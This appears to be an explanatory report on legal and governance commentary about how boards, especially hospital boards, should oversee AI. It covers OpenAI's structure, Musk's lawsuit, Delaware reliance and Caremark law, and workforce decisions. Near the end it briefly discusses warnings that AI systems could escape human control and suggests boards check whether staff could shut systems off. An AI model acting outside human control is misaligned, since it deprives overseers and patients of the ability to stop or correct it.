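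*The OpenAI Governance Crisis*, a January 2024 NACD article, put more blame on the structure itself, calling its mix of nonprofit and for-profit entities "not only confusing but ultimately combustible." Foley & Lardner's warning against mistaking legal control for actual power fits the events best. Everyone involved knew the board had authority once it had used it, and Microsoft and the employees still prevailed.

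In October 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI end both the nonprofit's control and the cap on returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and it agreed. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests.

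The conditions for this change appear in the California agreement and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
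- Directors who serve on both boards receive yearly training on their duties to each.

These terms address many of the concerns Peregrine, Louthian and Elson had about OpenAI's mission and structure. They do not cap investors' returns. The attorneys general relied instead on control, directors' duties and a committee with real powers, which is consistent with the article's view that a cap does not make a business charitable.

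The safeguards have an obvious weakness, because the two boards can share most of their members. Delaware required only that the nonprofit have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year. The others may have to supervise decisions they made as company directors, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training on keeping the two roles separate. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The firing of Altman was arguably an attempt to use that control, but its failure supports Weissman's argument.

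Legal scholars disagree about how such a structure is likely to fail. Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups, so that safety does not depend on each company's design. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry instead that unelected directors can override investors in pursuit of a social mission, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). OpenAI's directors had that power in 2023, but their decision lasted less than a week.

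### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

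After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). As the Daily Journal reported, Musk argued in part that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not learn of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019, well outside the three-year limit.

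The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court, although the judge suggested the appeal would be hard to win. Unless the appeal revives it, the case will not test the article's reasoning about charitable purpose. So far, the attorneys general's conditions support that reasoning, but no court ruling on OpenAI does.

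Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in a Fortune commentary that a nonprofit charter had not saved OpenAI's mission. He wanted courts to examine whether boards take decisions about technology seriously, much as courts already do when a board sells a company or fires its chief executive. Such review would give legal force to the disciplined decision-making that Peregrine and his co-authors recommended. Peregrine appears to have published nothing further on the dispute.

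## Whether boards can keep up with AI: his arguments in 2026

Through 2024 Peregrine assumed that a board with the right committees and reports could oversee AI, but by 2026 he was less sure. In an AHLA podcast dated April 10, 2026, he told Rob Gerberry, chief legal officer of the health system Summa Health, that directors might soon conclude they had neither the time nor the knowledge for the job.

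Peregrine expected some of these directors to resign because they saw AI as a risk to themselves, and others to stay but leave AI to management and outside advisers. He thought those who stayed would be defaulting on their role as directors, even if management never misled anyone, because the board would answer every AI proposal with "whatever you say."

Peregrine's evidence about the pace of AI came from his reading. He had seen a claim that AI's skills double every six to eight months, and he cited *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He joked that he was happy with the push-button phone on his desk, and he warned that there was probably an opposing view on everything he said. His argument does not depend on an exact rate, because if the doubling claim is even roughly right, a board that meets quarterly will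 meet only two or three times before AI's abilities double.

### Hours in a director's year

Peregrine said that studies, which he did not name, consistently put a director's annual commitment at 300 to 350 hours. He asked whether directors could add to those hours for AI, especially if they have demanding jobs or serve on other boards.

He did not estimate how much of that time should go to AI. If a tenth did, each director would have 30 to 35 hours a year for it. Two half-day training sessions and an hour on AI at each of four meetings would take about 12 of those hours. That would leave 18 to 23 hours a year, less than two a month, for reading to keep up with every AI system in a hospital and the law that applies to it.

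Surveys support his concern about knowledge. In the *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026), directors said they expect keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 percent said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, 39 percent cited insufficient expertise, up from 21 percent in 2025.

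Many of these boards are not recruiting to fix the problem. Only 27 percent of the directors said specialized expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, was very important in a new member, while 81 percent said the same of fit with the board's culture. PwC surveyed public companies, so its figures are only a rough guide to nonprofit hospital boards, whose members often serve unpaid.

The evidence on directors' time comes from PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of more than 500 executives. Forty-seven percent said their directors sat on too many other boards, and 34 percent said the board was not keeping pace with digital transformation. Yet 41 percent rated their boards excellent or good, the highest share in at least five years. Among health executives, 41 percent said their boards avoided hard or uncomfortable conversations, compared with 29 percent of executives overall. More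 time would not help a hospital board whose members are reluctant to ask whether an expensive AI system works.

Peregrine offered no evidence that directors had begun to resign over AI. Deference is a more likely danger than resignation, because a busy director can defer without announcing it or even noticing.

### The full board or a committee

The NACD report that Peregrine welcomed in 2024 spread responsibility for overseeing technology among all directors, which he calls a whole-of-board approach. In the podcast, he asked whether this was still workable or whether boards should hand much of the job to committees with delegated powers, such as technology and human capital committees. Such committees can make decisions for the board rather than only recommend them.

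If each director on a board of twelve spends 30 to 35 hours a year on AI, the board spends 360 to 420 hours in total. A committee of four could put in the same total by spending 90 to 105 hours each, which is enough to question vendors, read test results and follow one system from purchase to use. But the other eight directors would learn little about AI, and the NACD commission had warned against this kind of dependence on a few experts.

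Peregrine did not choose between the two, telling Gerberry, "I'm not saying yes or no." He suggested that boards also review their size, directors' terms, the support they get from executives, and how many outside boards those executives may join. His caution is understandable, since a small hospital with three AI products does not need the same structure as a system with three hundred. Given the hours involved, though, most large systems would do better with a committee that examines individual products, provided the full board still approves the overall strategy and hears about serious failures.

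### Getting warnings to the board

Peregrine wanted management to report signs of AI risk immediately to whichever committee was responsible, and to explain what the signs meant. He doubted that directors would recognize them as easily as they would a billing violation, so he asked for regular briefings on how reliable the hospital's current AI tools are, separate from the usual compliance reports. He also wanted the general counsel and the chief compliance officer to brief the compliance committee on state and federal laws that affect AI.

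He distinguished yellow flags from red ones but, as in his earlier advice, did not say what either would look like. The law professor Pierluigi Matera gives more usable examples in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post. He argues that directors should watch for signs that an AI monitoring system is failing, including a drop in the number of alerts or a mismatch between the system's results and outside evidence.

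Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort patient complaints and send the serious ones to its safety staff. The number it sends falls from forty a month to ten, while complaints to the state health department rise. The board may think care has improved unless it sees both figures, which should lead it to ask whether the software has stopped recognizing serious complaints.

### Relying on reports that AI helped write

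Boards need reports that are accurate as well as prompt, and AI now helps write some of them. Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen addressed this problem in *Can Boards Rely on AI-Assisted Management Reports?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog on October 9, 2026. They begin with the right of reliance, which legally protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from management or expert advisers. They trace this right to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management.

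Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, so directors who do not sit on a technology committee may rely on those who do. It also protects directors who rely on an outside adviser, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Many states have similar rules, which matter more to a hospital incorporated outside Delaware.

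An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, points out that AI fits awkwardly into this list because it is not a person who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility. Directors therefore have to rely on the people who use the software and check its output. Matera adds that Delaware law does not protect blind reliance. A board that adopts an AI system to monitor a critical risk, delegates all oversight of it and never reconsiders may get little protection.

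A hospital's chief quality officer might use AI to condense 2,000 incident reports into a six-page safety report for the board. If the software misfiled some wrong-dose incidents under equipment maintenance, the report could show medication errors falling when they were rising. The directors could probably still rely on the report if her staff had compared a sample of the original reports with the draft and she had told the board how they did it.

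The directors' position would be weaker if they knew that nobody checked the drafts, and weaker still if the head pharmacist had told them that the pharmacy's own count was going up. A Hoover Institution paper on AI and boards states the usual rule that directors may rely on management's information unless there are red flags. The pharmacist's count would be a red flag, and the directors would have to find out which figure was right.

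Mistakes of this kind reach boards. In *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, Gaetano (2026) reported that more than a quarter of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or an outside audience. Because the figure combines the two audiences, it does not show how often directors received the errors. Still, a board could reasonably ask management to mark which parts of a report AI drafted and to name the person who checked them.

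Directors who use AI to summarize what management sends them may introduce new errors. Goodwin (2026) argues that such tools become part of the board's own reporting system, so the board should approve them, set controls and review them periodically. In a PwC survey, 35 percent of directors listed overreliance on AI outputs among their main AI concerns.

The same tools could also ease the shortage of time that worries Peregrine. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) argues that AI can narrow the gap between what executives and part-time directors know. In the hospital example, a director could have AI compare the safety report with the pharmacy's records in minutes, although someone would still have to check any mismatch it found. But Jørgensen expects stakeholders to demand more diligence from boards as AI makes more analysis possible. That extra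 work could use up the time directors save on reading.

### What the courts require

Losing the right of reliance would not by itself make the hospital's directors liable. In a Caremark claim, a plaintiff still has to show bad faith, and a Boeing case shows how hard that is. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing overhauled its safety oversight and created a board committee for aerospace safety. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of one of its jets in midair. Shareholders sued, and on August 13, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims.

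The ruling reaffirmed the bad-faith standard, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) says shareholders have to allege fairly extreme facts to avoid dismissal.

The decision also helps Peregrine's case for faster reporting. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), thorough reports to the board about serious, recurring risks do not establish bad faith. This may reassure directors who might fear that every extra warning will become evidence against them. A red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that follows.

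Directors do sometimes lose at this stage. In a case about eXp World Holdings, the same court refused to dismiss claims that some directors and officers had failed to respond in good faith to clear red flags of workplace sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

These rulings suggest that the directors Peregrine expects to resign would be overestimating their legal risk. A director who studies AI and asks questions has made the effort the law requires, even if she still misses a problem. She is more exposed if she stops trying, particularly if she leaves all warnings to management, so fear of liability is a better reason to stay engaged than to resign.

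No Delaware court has yet applied these rules to AI oversight, as far as the published commentary shows. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported on May 14, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no court there had decided such a claim. Lawyers at Akerman also found no final decision in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, which they wrote in June.

Other AI disputes have reached the Delaware courts. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) covers a ruling that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment with false claims about a working AI product. In November, The D&O Diary reported a fiduciary suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI. Both cases concern how companies raise money rather than how well boards monitor AI, so Peregrine's expectation that courts will apply Caremark remains a reasonable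 prediction.

### Which job cuts need the board

Peregrine argued that boards have a fundamental obligation to monitor AI decisions that could displace many employees. He based this obligation on their general responsibility for the workforce. He quoted Martin Lipton, a founding partner of Wachtell, in support. Lipton advised boards to weigh the effects of technology on employees and communities instead of "myopically seeking immediate expense line efficiencies." Peregrine doubted that many boards followed this advice.

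He proposed an authority matrix, a document that sets out when management must bring such a decision to the board and whether the board has to approve it or only hear about it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital could let management decide alone on software that replaces five appointment schedulers, require advance notice to the board for a billing system that would eliminate 80 jobs, and require board approval for a contract that would close a department of 300. Setting these thresholds in advance would keep executives from deciding case by case whether the board needs to know.

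Peregrine also wanted boards to ask for employee training, hold executives accountable for the return on AI spending, and track how the workforce feels about the technology. He had drawn a similar lesson about workforce culture from OpenAI's staff revolt.

He tied this to Caremark by asking whether a threat to jobs is a yellow or a red flag. The connection is weak, because a lawful plan to cut 80 billing jobs is not a sign of illegality, and management would present it as good for the hospital's finances. Adopting the matrix is sensible governance, but a board that declined to do so would probably not face liability. That could change if the cuts endangered patients, for example by removing the staff who check an AI system's work.

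### Warnings from AI's developers

Peregrine also mentioned forecasts of job loss well beyond one hospital: Amodei's essay, predictions by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and a memo from Citrini Research that he said had shaken financial markets. He found them frightening and persuasive, but said no one knew how reliable they were.

He took a similar view of warnings that AI systems could act outside human control. He called these concerns "unsettling but legitimate" and questioned whether individual organizations could deal with them alone. He argued for taking such warnings seriously because they came from the people building the technology. That is a good reason for a board to listen, but it doesn't show that developers can forecast employment, which also depends on wages, regulation and how quickly employers change.

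Peregrine advised boards to investigate the warnings without accepting or dismissing them. He said the board or its technology committee should treat them as "serious projections made by serious people," question experts, and ask what each warning would mean for the organization, its employees and its community. The board should respond to any risk it confirms, but if it cannot confirm one, directors can "exhale and go back to the normal agenda."

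This procedure suits claims a hospital can check, such as a report that a product it already uses gives unsafe advice. It works less well for forecasts, because no committee can confirm today that AI will eliminate a quarter of office jobs in five years or that a future system will escape control. Under Peregrine's test, the board would return to its agenda each time, however severe the possible harm.

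Boards could instead ask how exposed their organizations would be if Amodei's forecast came true, which they can do without deciding whether he is right. For rogue AI, a hospital can find out which of its systems act without human approval, what records and equipment they can reach, and whether staff could shut them off and still treat patients. For job loss, it can estimate how many of its patients have insurance through an employer, since mass layoffs would reduce its income as well as harm its community.

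### Speaking publicly, and Washington's response

For problems too large for one organization, Peregrine suggested first sharing concerns with peers, within the limits of antitrust law, and asking trade associations to take positions. The organization could also speak publicly itself, which he called using its "social voice." He wanted boards to have a process for deciding whether an issue affects the organization and its mission, whether speaking would be in its interest, and whether it would make any difference. He did not urge them to speak out routinely.

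He acknowledged that many consumers dislike companies taking public positions and that opposing the administration can anger people in Washington. A 501(c)(3) hospital must also follow federal tax limits on lobbying and may not support or oppose political candidates. A process would be useful mainly because the board could settle these questions before a crisis, when a chief executive might otherwise speak for the hospital without asking it.

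Peregrine expected many companies to speak out because Washington was unlikely to step in soon. He saw no plan for an overarching federal system to regulate AI, though he told boards that existing federal rules and a growing patchwork of state laws probably covered some of what they did. His view has largely held true for hospitals. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that there is still no comprehensive federal AI statute, but that privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and medical device laws all apply. It also notes a June 2026 executive order to strengthen critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, against AI-related cyber threats.

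The federal government has done more about the companies that develop AI. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) linked the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, to more active board oversight. Because the commitments are voluntary, they impose no legal duties on the hospital boards that Peregrine advises.
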